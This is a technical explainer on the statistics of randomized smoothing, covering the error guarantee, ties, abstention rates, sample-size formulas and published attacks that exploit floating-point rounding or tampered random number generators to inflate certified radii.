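If two or more classes tie for the highest true probability, g(x) is undefined and Proposition 1 doesn't apply, but Hung and Fithian's argument still shows how PREDICT behaves.

In an exact tie, every class has at least one rival that is as likely or more likely. The conditional bound therefore applies to every possible leader, including the tied classes themselves:

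P(PREDICT returns any class) = Σ over all classes j of P(j leads) × P(the test rejects | j leads) ≤ α.

PREDICT abstains with probability at least 1 − α. The factor 1 − 1/K is absent because no leader counts as correct.

This affects Hung and Fithian's proposal to run the test at the higher level αK/(K − 1). Since the error rate is at most α(1 − 1/K), the higher level would bring the bound back up to α and let the test reject more often. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, objects that this fails if declaring a winner in an exact tie counts as an error. His counterexample uses normally distributed data, but the equivalent for votes is two equally likely classes that receive all the votes. In that case, apart from rounding, the ordinary test already declares a winner with probability α, so a higher level would push the error rate above α.

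The disagreement comes from how each side counts a tie. When several groups tie for first place, Hung and Fithian arbitrarily mark one as the best in their proof, so declaring that one the winner is not an error. Sood counts it as an error because the declared winner is not strictly better than the others. The difference is small for PREDICT with 1,000 classes, where the higher level would be 0.001001 instead of 0.001, but with two classes the higher level would be 0.002.

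### When a one-sided test is enough

Doubling α for two classes amounts to using a one-sided test. Sood shows that for two normally distributed groups with equal variances, an uncorrected one-sided test comparing the winner with the loser can establish that the winner's mean is at least as large as the loser's. Establishing that it is strictly larger requires the two-sided test.

The difference comes from the case where the means are exactly equal, the only case where "larger" and "at least as large" differ. In that case, "the winner is at least as large" is true whichever group wins, so a test of that claim can't make a mistake. If the means are unequal, a mistake is possible in only one direction, when the group with the smaller mean wins by a large margin.

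The same reasoning applies to a smoothed classifier with two classes. If g(x) is defined, the wrong class has a probability below one half, so it gets 66 or more of 100 votes with probability below 0.0009. A one-sided version of PREDICT at α = 0.001 could therefore return a leader with 66 votes and still return the wrong class at most 0.1% of the time. In an exact tie, however, it would return a class in 0.18% of runs, as calculated at the start of this section, so lowering the requirement by one vote would give up the guarantee for ties.

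Sood's proof uses the fact that the better of two groups wins at least half of the time. With three or more classes, the most likely class may win less than half of the time, so the argument doesn't carry over to PREDICT in general.

### Earlier tests for finding the best group

The idea of testing only the winner against the runner-up predates the proof that it works for votes. Gutmann and Maymin (1987) showed that it works for independent samples of equal size from log-concave location families, such as normal distributions that differ only in their means. Stefansson, Kim and Hsu (1988) gave another proof for the same setting, along with a lower limit for the winner's advantage.

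Neither result covers vote counts, because the counts of different classes add up to n and so are not independent. According to Hung and Fithian, Nettleton (2009) justified a version of the test for multinomial data, but only as an approximation for large samples. Their own theorem holds for any sample size and also covers other kinds of data, such as the numbers of patients who respond to different treatments, or the wins of players in a round-robin tournament.

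For multinomial data, the best earlier method with a guarantee at finite sample sizes was the fixed threshold of Gupta and Nagel (1967). In the poll of 50 people and ten candidates described earlier, it finds the favorite only about a third as often as Hung and Fithian's binomial test, because it requires a larger lead. In a typical sample, the favorite gets about 15 votes and the runner-up perhaps 7, a lead of 8. At α = 0.05, the fixed threshold is roughly 1.645 × √50, or about 12 votes. The binomial test uses only the 22 votes for the top two and requires a lead of about 9. Both methods miss the favorite in this sample, but a slightly larger lead would be enough for the binomial test.

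The comparison slightly favors the newer test because Hung and Fithian ran it at the raised level αK/(K − 1), here 0.056 instead of 0.05. PREDICT's version would be a little less powerful. With two candidates, the raised level turns the two-sided test into a one-sided one, which is equivalent to Gupta and Nagel's method. With ten candidates, the raised level can explain only a small part of the gap between the two methods.

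A different mistake is to test the leader against an even split among all the options. Hung and Fithian found an example in a study by Uhls and Greenfield (2012), who asked 20 children which of seven values mattered most for their future. Eight chose fame and five chose benevolence. The researchers tested whether the probability of choosing fame was above 1/7 and reported a p-value of 0.006. That is evidence that the seven values aren't all equally popular, but it doesn't show that fame is the most popular. The test of fame against benevolence, 8 votes to 5, has a p-value of 0.58. Comparing the leading class's share with 1/K in randomized smoothing would be the same mistake.

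### Beyond the first place

Another part of Hung and Fithian's theorem gives a lower limit for the winner's advantage. In the Iowa poll, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the votes of the top two candidates shows that Trump had at least 7.5% more support than Cruz. This limit is valid without correction, even though the data determined which two candidates to compare. A more exact calculation that conditions on Trump's lead raises the limit to 10.8%.

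After establishing the winner, the user verifies lower ranks by comparing second place with third, then third with fourth, and so on, stopping at the first comparison that isn't significant. The probability of declaring any incorrect rank is at most α. In the Iowa poll, this procedure confirms the first four places at α = 0.05 and then stops because the next two candidates have 36 votes each.

### A simpler derivation and a problem with ties

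Sood derives the test from a general rule for p-values that a researcher decides whether to use after seeing them. Suppose a p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, and the researcher uses it only when it is below 1/2. When it is used, it is uniform between 0 and 1/2, so doubling it makes it valid again. In a comparison of two groups, the one-sided p-value for the winner is always below 1/2, and doubling it gives the two-sided test. With more groups, the researcher divides the p-value by the cutoff that corresponds to winning, which is the same truncation as in Hung and Fithian's proof. Sood proves that the rule also holds for most commonly used p-values that aren't uniform under the null hypothesis.

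He also finds that Hung and Fithian don't handle tied counts correctly. His example has three groups with four trials each and a success probability of 1/2. If each group has two successes, the winner is drawn at random, so each group wins with probability 1/3. Their formula for the p-value against a single rival doesn't account for this, and in his simulation the conditional error rate exceeds α. He gives a corrected formula that includes the number of tied groups.

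The problem does not affect PREDICT. If class 1 leads alone, every class below the runner-up has fewer than m/2 votes. An equal split between the leader and the runner-up would then be a tie between those two only, so the correct fraction is one half, as in the calculation above. Three-way ties can arise when computing the p-values against lower-ranked classes, but with the correct fractions these p-values are no larger than the one against the runner-up. If the observed counts tie for first place, PREDICT abstains.

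### Where testing only the runner-up fails

The shortcut of testing only the runner-up depends on the symmetry of the multinomial coefficient, which doesn't change when two classes swap counts. Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, give an example without such symmetry, using normally distributed measurements with unequal variances. Four of five groups have similar means and very small variances, while the fifth has a slightly higher mean and a very large variance.

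The fifth group is the best, but its single measurement can easily fall well below the others. The winner and the runner-up then both come from the precisely measured groups, and the test between them can give a p-value as small as 0.000000002. The test would declare the winner best with great confidence, although the fifth group's measurement is so noisy that it gives almost no information about that group's mean. At α = 0.05, this test declares a false winner at least 34.4% of the time.

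Goldwasser and colleagues solve the problem by computing the truncated p-value against every rival and using the largest. In their example, the largest is 0.42, from the noisy fifth group, so the test doesn't reject. With equal variances, the largest always comes from the runner-up, and their method reduces to the familiar test.

PREDICT's votes have the required symmetry because each noisy copy contributes one equally weighted vote. If some copies had more weight than others, the counts would not be multinomial, and neither the binomial p-value nor the proof that it is enough to test the top class against the runner-up would apply without further work.

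## What exactly does the 1 - alpha guarantee promise?

Cohen and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either returns g(x) or abstains. The bound doesn't determine how often it does each, so PREDICT may return g(x) almost every time on one input and abstain almost every time on another.

The probability is over the noise, the only thing that differs between calls on the same input. The bound holds for every input, but only for a single call. Repeated calls and large sets of inputs need a separate analysis, given later.

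### How often a returned class is wrong

A user who has just received a class will want to know how likely it is to be wrong. That is a different probability from the one in the bound. The bound limits the joint error, which is the probability that PREDICT returns a class and the class is wrong. The user is asking about the conditional error, which is the probability that the class is wrong given that PREDICT returned one:

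conditional error = P(PREDICT returns a wrong class) / P(PREDICT returns any class).

The numerator is at most α, but the denominator can be just as small. For the earlier input with two classes, p_A = 0.51 and p_B = 0.49, a million calls to PREDICT with n = 100 and α = 0.001 return the right class 875 times on average, return the wrong class 210 times and abstain the other 998,915 times. The joint error is 0.00021, well within the bound. But PREDICT returns a class only about once in 920 calls, and 19% of the classes it returns are wrong.

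The conditional error falls quickly as the gap between the classes grows:

| True probabilities | Calls that return a class | Wrong classes per million calls | Share of returned classes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.11% | 210 | 19% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.98% | 7.6 | 0.08% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 9.1% | 0.04 | 0.00005% |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 99.9% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

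With class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, PREDICT returns a class on nearly every call, so the joint and conditional errors are almost equal. With 0.55 and 0.45, PREDICT still abstains 99% of the time, but the conditional error is below α.

The error rate in the first row is as high as 19% because even a lopsided sample is weak evidence when the classes are nearly tied. A 67 to 33 split in favor of the right class is only (0.51/0.49)^34, or about 3.9, times as likely as the same split in favor of the wrong class. So when PREDICT draws a 67 to 33 split on this input, the leading class is wrong about one time in five. With class probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the ratio is about 900.

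As two classes approach an exact tie, the conditional error, which is the probability that a returned class is wrong, approaches one half. With ten nearly tied classes, it approaches nine tenths. This happens with any test that has a fixed n, treats all classes alike, and doesn't always abstain, because near a tie it returns each tied class about equally often. Such a test can't limit the conditional error to alpha for every input, so the guarantee has to count abstentions as successes.

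Hung and Fithian's theorem bounds the probability that the test rejects, given that a wrong class leads. That probability is also easy to confuse with the conditional error, which is the probability that a wrong class leads, given that the test rejects.

On ordinary images, the difference is small. In the ImageNet experiment of Cohen and colleagues with n = 100 and α = 0.001, PREDICT returned a class for 88% of the test images. The joint error is at most 0.1% on each image, so the expected number of wrong classes is at most 0.1/88, or about 0.11%, of the expected number returned. But this bound is an average over the test set, and the conditional error can be much higher on an image where PREDICT usually abstains.

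### The bound does not limit abstentions

A procedure that always abstains never returns a wrong class, so it satisfies the guarantee at any α, but it is useless. PREDICT always abstains when n = 10 and α = 0.001.

The level α limits the probability of a type I error, which is rejecting a true null hypothesis. Abstaining when one class is more likely is a type II error. Lowering α makes type I errors rarer but type II errors more common. Drawing more samples makes type II errors rarer without raising α.

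Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, confuse abstention with error in their summary of PREDICT. They write that "with probability at most α it will abstain" and that it otherwise returns the smoothed classifier's answer, g(x). Both claims are wrong. If the base classifier returns two classes with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstains with probability 0.999, and one in five of the classes it returns is not g(x).

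This doesn't affect their results, because their own procedure, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, uses a different test. They introduce that test two sections later and correctly explain that a sound procedure must control type I errors, and that fewer type II errors mean fewer abstentions.

### The true label is a separate question

The guarantee concerns whether PREDICT's answer matches g(x), and g can misclassify the picture. Suppose the photograph shows a husky, but the base classifier labels 70% of noisy copies "wolf" and 30% "husky". Then g(x) is "wolf", so returning "wolf" is not an error under the guarantee.

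Cohen and colleagues call a returned class *accurate* if it equals g(x) and *correct* if it equals the true label. In the husky example, "wolf" is accurate but incorrect. If PREDICT returned "husky" because of an unusual sample, the answer would be correct but inaccurate, so it would count as an error under the guarantee.

They measured both on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. With n = 100, 65% of the images got an answer that was both correct and accurate, and 23% got one that was accurate but incorrect. PREDICT abstained on the rest, and inaccurate answers rounded to zero. About 26% of the returned classes were therefore mislabeled, even though almost all of them matched g(x). (The researchers used the leading class among 100,000 votes as a stand-in for g(x).)

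More samples can't fix this. When n increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of images that PREDICT answered correctly rose from 65% to 69%, but the share it answered incorrectly rose from 23% to 30%. g misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT abstained at n = 100, so the extra samples turned more of those abstentions into incorrect answers than correct ones.

The same applies to CERTIFY. A certified radius around the husky would show only that small perturbations cannot change the prediction from "wolf" to another class. Cohen and colleagues therefore count an image toward certified accuracy only if the predicted class is correct as well as certified.

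### Slips in the documentation

The code comment on the `predict` method, which appears in Microsoft's copy, says that with probability at least 1 − α "the class returned by this method will equal g(x)". It leaves out abstention. If the claim applies only to returned classes, the 19% in the table contradicts it. The claim is even further off if it applies to all calls, because PREDICT returns g(x) in only 0.09% of calls on that input.

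Cohen and colleagues do mention abstention in their instructions for the code, where they write that the function either abstains or returns "a class which equals g(x) with probability at least 1 - alpha". This is correct if the probability applies to the whole sentence, but most readers would probably attach it to the returned class. The instructions for CERTIFY avoid the ambiguity by stating that the probability of returning a class other than g(x) is at most α.

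The instructions also call α "the confidence level", although the comment in the code correctly calls it the failure probability. A user who wants 99.9% confidence might therefore enter 0.999 instead of 0.001. With n = 100 and two classes, PREDICT would then in effect be a plain majority vote, abstaining only on a 50 to 50 split, since even a 51 to 49 split has a p-value of 0.92, below 0.999.

### What the bound assumes about the votes

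The proof requires independent noise samples from the same distribution, and a base classifier that doesn't change while PREDICT is collecting votes.

Suppose a programming error makes the code use every noise sample twice. The 100 votes then contain only 50 independent ones, and 34 of those are enough for PREDICT to return a class at α = 0.001, because they count as 68 votes. With two nearly tied classes, PREDICT would return the wrong one in about 0.8% of calls, almost eight times the supposed limit of 0.1%.

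The base classifier may itself be random, as long as its randomness is independent from one noisy copy to the next and its output does not depend on earlier calls. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns class 0 in its first million calls and class 1 afterwards. A test finished within the first million calls would find unanimous support for class 0, and one started after them would find the same for class 1. Batch normalization in training mode, mentioned earlier, breaks the assumption less obviously.

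The binomial test is valid for independent noise draws from any fixed distribution, Gaussian or not. PREDICT finds the most likely class under that distribution with the same error bound. But if the distribution is not the intended one, that class may not be g(x), and a radius from CERTIFY may be false because the radius formula relies on Gaussian noise.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of every addition, so adding noise to a number cannot produce some values. Voráček and Hein illustrate this with an 8-bit format that has no number between 4.25 and 4.5. In that format, 6.5 − 4.5 is 2 and 6.5 − 4.25 is 2.25, so adding noise to 6.5 can never produce 2.125, although the format can represent it. A noisy value can therefore give information about the original value that it would not give in exact arithmetic.

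Voráček and Hein built a classifier that exploits this. It takes a single number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back and returns class 1 if the result is exactly the number it started with. In exact arithmetic, it would always return class 1. On a computer, it returns class 1 for almost every noisy copy of 210/255, but for 46% of noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5, 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the standard method certifies that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within 1.26 of 210/255. But the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

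The binomial test still works in this example. PREDICT would return class 1 at 210/255 and class 0 at 0, which are the most likely classes under the noise the computer actually produces. The claim that the two answers must agree is false.

For images, the effect can be far stronger, because the classifier can use every pixel value to identify the source of a noisy copy. Voráček and Hein merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two and built a classifier for them. The standard method certified a radius of 3 around each of 1,000 test images, although each had an adversarial example at a distance of at most 1. They warn that a company could use such a classifier to fake robustness on a test set it knows in advance.

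Their solution is to round noisy pixel values to a fixed grid and draw the rounded values directly, using random 64-bit integers and precomputed probabilities. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that any value is wrong is below 0.000004. Even if every such mistake led to an error, a bound of 0.001 would rise only to 0.001004. With this method, the certified radius in the one-number example falls to 0.6, which no longer reaches 0.

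For ordinary networks, the correction changes certified accuracy very little. On 500 CIFAR-10 test images, certified accuracy with the new method was within 0.4 percentage points of the standard method at every radius and noise level in the main comparison. The time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when all images shared the same noise samples, and to 31.70 seconds when each had its own. So there is little sign that rounding has distorted published results for ordinary networks, but the standard method can't rule out such distortion for a network designed to exploit rounding.

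Jin and colleagues (2022) reported an earlier attack in which rounding errors let them find adversarial examples inside certified radii. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and suspect that sampling error explains it. As they understand the attack, Jin and colleagues evaluated g by a plain majority vote, so a wrong class could have led by chance. The attack also tried many perturbations in turn, which made such an error more likely to occur at least once. Requiring a statistically significant lead, as PREDICT does, would address the problem with the plain majority vote but not the problem of repeated attempts.

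### Weak or manipulated random numbers

The corrected method still assumes that the computer can produce the equivalent of fair coin tosses. In practice, software uses a pseudorandom number generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, examined what happens when an attacker tampers with the generator. They cite a precedent from cryptography, where the US National Security Agency promoted a generator with a hidden weakness.

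They first replaced the Gaussian noise with other distributions and ran certification on 500 CIFAR-10 images at α = 0.001. One replacement made all the noise positive, which changed whether the predicted class was correct for 85 of the 500 images. So at least 17% of the answers changed, far more than sampling error at α = 0.001 could explain. They changed because the procedure was finding the most likely class under the wrong noise.

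A subtler attack changes one bit in some of the generator's 64-bit numbers, which turns negative noise values into positive ones. Its strongest form made all the noise positive and inflated one certified radius 81-fold. It inflated the radius by more than half for 28% of the images that kept their class. A weaker form, which changed only some of the negative values, still inflated 9% of the radii by more than half, and the largest increase was 18-fold.

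Dahiya and colleagues conclude that NIST's standard tests for random number generators miss such attacks, but whether they do depends on how much data the tests use. With a million bits per run, the weaker form passed the simplest test, which checks for equal numbers of zeros and ones, in only 299 of 1,000 runs, while NIST expects at least 980. The pass rate fell clearly only above 100,000 bits, far more than the 100 bits NIST recommends as a minimum for this test.

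Testing the noise for normality is more direct but also imperfect. On 5,000 noise values, a common normality test easily detected the weaker form. It missed another attack, which shifts some of the noise toward zero and inflated one radius sixfold. The p-value for that attack was 0.045, above the 0.01 cutoff NIST recommends for its own tests.

These attacks require access to the software or hardware that produces the noise. The researchers altered the default generator of NumPy, a Python library, but the published smoothing code draws its noise with PyTorch, so an attacker would have to alter PyTorch's generator instead. Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several normality tests on about 100,000 values of the Gaussian noise, because no single test caught every attack. Continuous testing is impractical, since NIST's test suite alone takes hours to run.

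## How often does the procedure abstain, and how many samples does it need?

PREDICT's error bound holds for any number of samples, but its abstention rate depends heavily on that number, and also on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. A normal approximation relates the abstention rate to the sample count and this gap, and so gives the approximate number of samples PREDICT needs on a given input.

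### The sample-size formula

With n noisy copies, the most likely class leads the second most likely by n(p_A − p_B) votes on average. Together they get about n(p_A + p_B) votes. For large counts, PREDICT returns a class when the lead exceeds about z_(α/2) × √m, where m is the two classes' total. Here z_q is the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q, so z_(α/2) is 3.29 at α = 0.001. Setting the average lead equal to the required lead gives

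n(p_A − p_B) = z_(α/2) × √(n(p_A + p_B)).

Solving for n gives the sample size at which PREDICT answers about half the time, because the actual lead falls above its average about as often as below it. To abstain less often, with probability β, the average lead must exceed the required lead by another z_β standard deviations. The standard deviation of the lead is about √(n(p_A + p_B)), so

n ≈ (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × (p_A + p_B) / (p_A − p_B)².

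The table gives the result at α = 0.001 for three values of β, for which z_β is 0, 1.28 and 2.33.

| p_A and p_B | Abstains 50% of the time | Abstains 10% of the time | Abstains 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 30 | 58 | 88 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 270 | 520 | 790 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 3,200 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 27,000 | 52,000 | 79,000 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 110 | 210 | 320 |

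The approximation is good enough for planning. With class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and n = 270, PREDICT needs 163 votes for the leading class and gets them about 48% of the time.

The formula underestimates the number of samples needed when several classes have probabilities close to the runner-up's. PREDICT compares the top class with whichever of these classes got the most votes, and that class has usually received more votes than expected. If one class has probability 0.3 and seven others have 0.1 each, PREDICT needs roughly 50% more samples than the 110 in the table to have an even chance of returning an answer.

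### Why a small margin costs more than a small alpha

The margin p_A − p_B matters most because the formula divides by its square. Going from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.51 and 0.49 cuts the margin from 0.2 to 0.02, so PREDICT needs a hundred times as many samples. The average vote lead grows in proportion to n, but its random variation grows in proportion to √n, so halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed.

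The sum p_A + p_B is the expected share of votes that go to the top two classes, and only these votes add random variation to the lead. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same margin as 0.3 and 0.1, which is 0.2. In the second case only 40% of the votes go to the two classes, so the lead varies less and PREDICT needs 40% as many samples.

Lowering α takes few extra samples because the tails of the normal distribution fall off so quickly that a slightly higher threshold makes a false lead far rarer. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each tenfold reduction in α adds only about 110 to the number of samples needed for an even chance of an answer. An error limit of one in a million takes about 600 samples, compared with 270 for one in a thousand. Similarly, when Cohen and colleagues varied α for CERTIFY on ImageNet, the share of images that it classified correctly and certified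 at a given radius changed little.

The user can't look up the right n for an image, because p_A and p_B are unknown. The formula is more useful in the other direction. With two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT has an even chance of answering when the margin is 3.29/√n, which is 0.33 at n = 100, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and 0.03 at n = 10,000. A user can choose n according to how small a margin is worth resolving. (Drawing votes until the test succeeds would need a different test, covered later.)

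### The ImageNet experiment

How often PREDICT abstains depends on how many images have small margins. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues measured the abstention rate in the ImageNet experiment described earlier, using a 50-layer network as the base classifier, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Samples, n | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 0.15 seconds |
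| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | not reported |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 15 seconds |

One sentence in their appendix gives the abstention rate at n = 10,000 as 4%. This must be an error, and the figure was probably copied from the row for n = 1,000. The main text agrees with the table, and the last row would add up to 103% if the abstention rate were 4%.

According to the formula, each tenfold increase in n makes the smallest resolvable margin about 3.2 times smaller. If images are spread evenly over the range of small margins, the abstention rate should fall by the same factor, from 12% to 3.8% and then 1.2%. The measured rates in the table match these after rounding. If the pattern continues, PREDICT would abstain on about 0.4% of images with 100,000 samples, and would take around two minutes per image.

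Extra samples improve accuracy only a little, because g gets most of these images wrong anyway. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 takes a hundred times as long and raises the share of correct answers by four percentage points. Cohen and colleagues conclude that n = 100 is enough in practice. That is reasonable if the aim is a high share of correct answers on ordinary images, but less so if every abstention has a drawback, such as requiring a person to look at the image.

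### CERTIFY abstains for other reasons

More recent papers mostly report abstention rates for CERTIFY or similar procedures, which aren't directly comparable with the rates above. CERTIFY uses a small first sample to guess the most likely class. It then draws n fresh votes, computes a lower confidence bound on that class's probability, and abstains unless the bound is above one half. With n = 200 and α = 0.001, the guessed class needs at least 123 votes.

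The same normal approximation gives the sample size for an even chance of an answer from CERTIFY:

n ≈ z_α² / (2p_A − 1)².

With only two classes, 2p_A − 1 equals p_A − p_B, so the two procedures need nearly the same number of samples. For 0.6 and 0.4, CERTIFY needs about 240 and PREDICT about 270. (CERTIFY needs slightly fewer because its test is one-sided.)

With more than two classes, the procedures can abstain at very different rates. If p_A is 0.40 and p_B is 0.15, PREDICT has a 50% chance of answering with about 95 samples, while CERTIFY will almost always abstain however many it draws. CERTIFY will also usually abstain if it picked the wrong class from its initial set of samples.

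CERTIFY needs large samples mainly to certify large radii. Even if all n votes agree, the radius it returns is at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At α = 0.001, this limit is 1.50σ for n = 100, 3.20σ for n = 10,000 and 3.81σ for n = 100,000. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples for most of their certificates, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

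*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which applies smoothing to models that process both images and text, estimates how much radius is lost on average by taking only n samples. The loss is about 1.64 × z_α/√n of the radius that unlimited samples would give, assuming that p_A is at least about 0.7 on most inputs. At α = 0.001, that is 16% for n = 1,000 and 5% for n = 10,000. As in the formula for PREDICT, α enters only through a normal quantile, so lowering it to 0.0001 raises the loss at n = 10,000 from 5% to 6%.

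*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) adds noise to the network's weights as well as to the image, but still uses CERTIFY's two samples and its rule of abstaining unless the bound exceeds one half.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses a different abstention rule for models that first describe an input as a list of human-readable concepts and then classify the list. The procedure adds noise by randomly flipping concepts on or off, computes Bonferroni-corrected confidence bounds for every class, and abstains unless the leading class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound.

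This rule can return a class with less than half the votes, as PREDICT can, but it needs more samples. With ten classes, 20 bounds sharing α = 0.001, and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 for the top two classes, the normal approximation gives about 220 samples for a 50% chance of returning a class, compared with 110 for PREDICT. The procedure needs the extra samples to bound all the class probabilities for its robustness guarantee. PREDICT doesn't need these bounds.

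### Abstention rates in 2026

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses smoothing to make a model's answers reveal less about the person they concern. If every input within some radius gets the same answer, an observer can't tell from the answer which of those inputs the person submitted. In one experiment, a classifier uses medical and insurance records to predict whether a patient is high-risk. The experiment uses CERTIFY's abstention rule at α = 0.01, although PREDICT would behave similarly with two classes.

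At the lowest noise level, σ = 0.1, the procedure abstained on 0.09% of records with 1,000 samples and 0.03% with 5,000. At σ = 1.0, the rates were 8.12% and 3.63%, because more noise pushes more records towards an even split. At this noise level, taking five times as many samples cut the abstention rate by a factor of 2.24, almost exactly the √5 that the formula predicts when margins are evenly spread.

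Abstention rates were much higher in network intrusion detection. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, fine-tuned two language models with eight billion parameters each to classify network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. A program turns each connection's measurements into a text prompt, and the model answers with a class. Li compared adding noise to every measurement with adding it only to those an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. Li ran CERTIFY with 20 votes for the guess, 200 for the bound, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25.

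| Model and dataset | Abstained, noise on all features | Abstained, noise on attacker-controlled features |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 | 68% | 8% |
| LLaMA3-8B on HIKARI-2021 | 15% | 3% |
| LLaMA3-8B on RT-IoT2022 | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 | 44% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B on HIKARI-2021 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B on RT-IoT2022 | 27% | 60% |

Most of the drop from 68% to 8% in the first row, which the paper highlights, comes from a mismatch between training and testing. Li had trained the models with noise on the attacker-controlled features only, so noise on the other features made their votes less consistent. In the first row, the share of inputs both correctly classified and certified at a small radius was 76% with the restricted noise and 4% with noise on all features. Training a separate model with noise on all features raised the 4% to 57%.

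Training mattered even more on RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. Li's default training set included two noisy copies of each example. Increasing this to four reduced abstentions under the restricted noise from 78% to 12% for LLaMA3-8B and from 60% to 3% for Qwen3-8B.

Drawing more votes helped much less. Li compared 200 votes with 1,000 for all six combinations, using the better-trained models for RT-IoT2022. If small margins caused the abstentions, five times as many votes should have more than halved them. That happened in one case, LLaMA3-8B on HIKARI-2021, where abstentions fell from 9.2% to 4.2%. For the same model on CIC-IDS-2018, they fell only from 9.4% to 8.8%.

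The certified radii suggest why. For LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, the median radius was 0.456, the largest that 200 votes allow at this noise level, so at least half of the certified inputs had unanimous votes. Most inputs were clear enough for 200 votes. Many of the rest probably had no class with a probability above one half, so CERTIFY would abstain on them at any sample size, though PREDICT might have answered on some.

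Small differences between Li's abstention rates mean little, because each dataset contributed only 120 to 168 test inputs. For Qwen3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, the rate at 200 votes was 14% in the main comparison and 23.1% in the comparison of sample sizes.

### How to score an abstention

An evaluation can count an abstention as an error, leave it out of the accuracy figure and report it separately, or replace it with the leading class. The choice can reverse the apparent effect of drawing more samples. These are the accuracies for the ImageNet experiment under two of the rules:

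| Samples, n | Accuracy with abstentions as errors | Accuracy on answered images only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 70% |

If abstentions count as errors, accuracy rises with n, because replacing an abstention with an answer can't lower it. Accuracy on answered images alone falls as n grows, because the procedure answers more of the harder images. If the procedure returned the leading class instead of abstaining, accuracy would probably be close to 69% at every n in the table, because even at n = 100 the leading class is usually g(x) when its lead is too small to pass the test.

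The same reversal occurs in the medical records experiment. At σ = 1.0, Jin and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 81.95% to 84.21% when the sample size went from 1,000 to 5,000. These figures must count abstentions as errors. If they covered only answered records, the number of correct answers would have risen by 5.9% of all records, more than the 4.5% that gained an answer. Replacing abstentions with the leading class couldn't explain the rise either, because the leader after 1,000 votes is already the right one in all but the closest cases. Accuracy on answered records therefore fell from 89.2% to 87.4%.

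Li reports accuracy under two of the rules. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as an error, so a model can't score well by answering only easy inputs. "Smooth accuracy" uses the smoothed classifier's best guess even where the procedure abstains. For LLaMA3-8B on RT-IoT2022 with default training, smooth accuracy was 36%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 4%. The procedure abstained on 78% of inputs, so it can't have answered more than 22% correctly at any radius.

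Jin and colleagues argue that the right rule for handling abstentions depends on what the evaluation measures. In the medical experiment they measure the certified radius, and an input that fails certification has no radius. Leaving out those cases would overstate the guarantee, so they report the abstention rate.

When Jin and colleagues test smoothing against a model inversion attack, their classifier never abstains and always returns the class with the most votes. The attacker tries to reconstruct a typical face for one of the people a face classifier recognizes, by changing an artificial image step by step and watching when the predicted name changes. If the classifier could abstain, the attack might fail only because the classifier refused to answer, and they wanted to know whether smoothing itself hides the information the attacker needs. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 and 100 votes reduced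 the attack's success rate from 73% to 4%.

They also tried a smaller sample of ten votes, where abstention would have dominated the result. Even at α = 0.01, PREDICT returns a class from that sample only if all ten votes agree. Without abstention, the classifier is a plain majority vote, and α no longer limits how often it returns a class other than g(x). The drop from 73% to 4% therefore doesn't show how well an attack would work against PREDICT, which can abstain.

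## Can an attacker force an abstention inside the certified radius?

Yes, because although no perturbation inside the certified radius can change g's answer, one may bring the probabilities of the two most likely classes so close together that PREDICT abstains. Cohen and colleagues point this out in the paper that introduced both procedures. The radius from CERTIFY applies to g, which nobody can evaluate exactly, while a user of the deployed system sees only what PREDICT returns.

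### How CERTIFY computes a radius

CERTIFY takes two separate samples of noisy votes:

1. Draw a small first sample and take its leading class as a guess.
2. Draw n new votes and count how many, k, go to the guessed class.
3. Compute a lower bound, p_low, on that class's true probability.
4. If p_low is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise, abstain.

In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 votes for the guess and 100,000 for the bound.

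Step 3 uses the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which runs a binomial test in reverse. Instead of fixing the probability at 1/2 and asking how surprising the count is, it looks for the probability at which a count of k or more would have a chance of exactly α:

P(Bin(n, p_low) ≥ k) = α.

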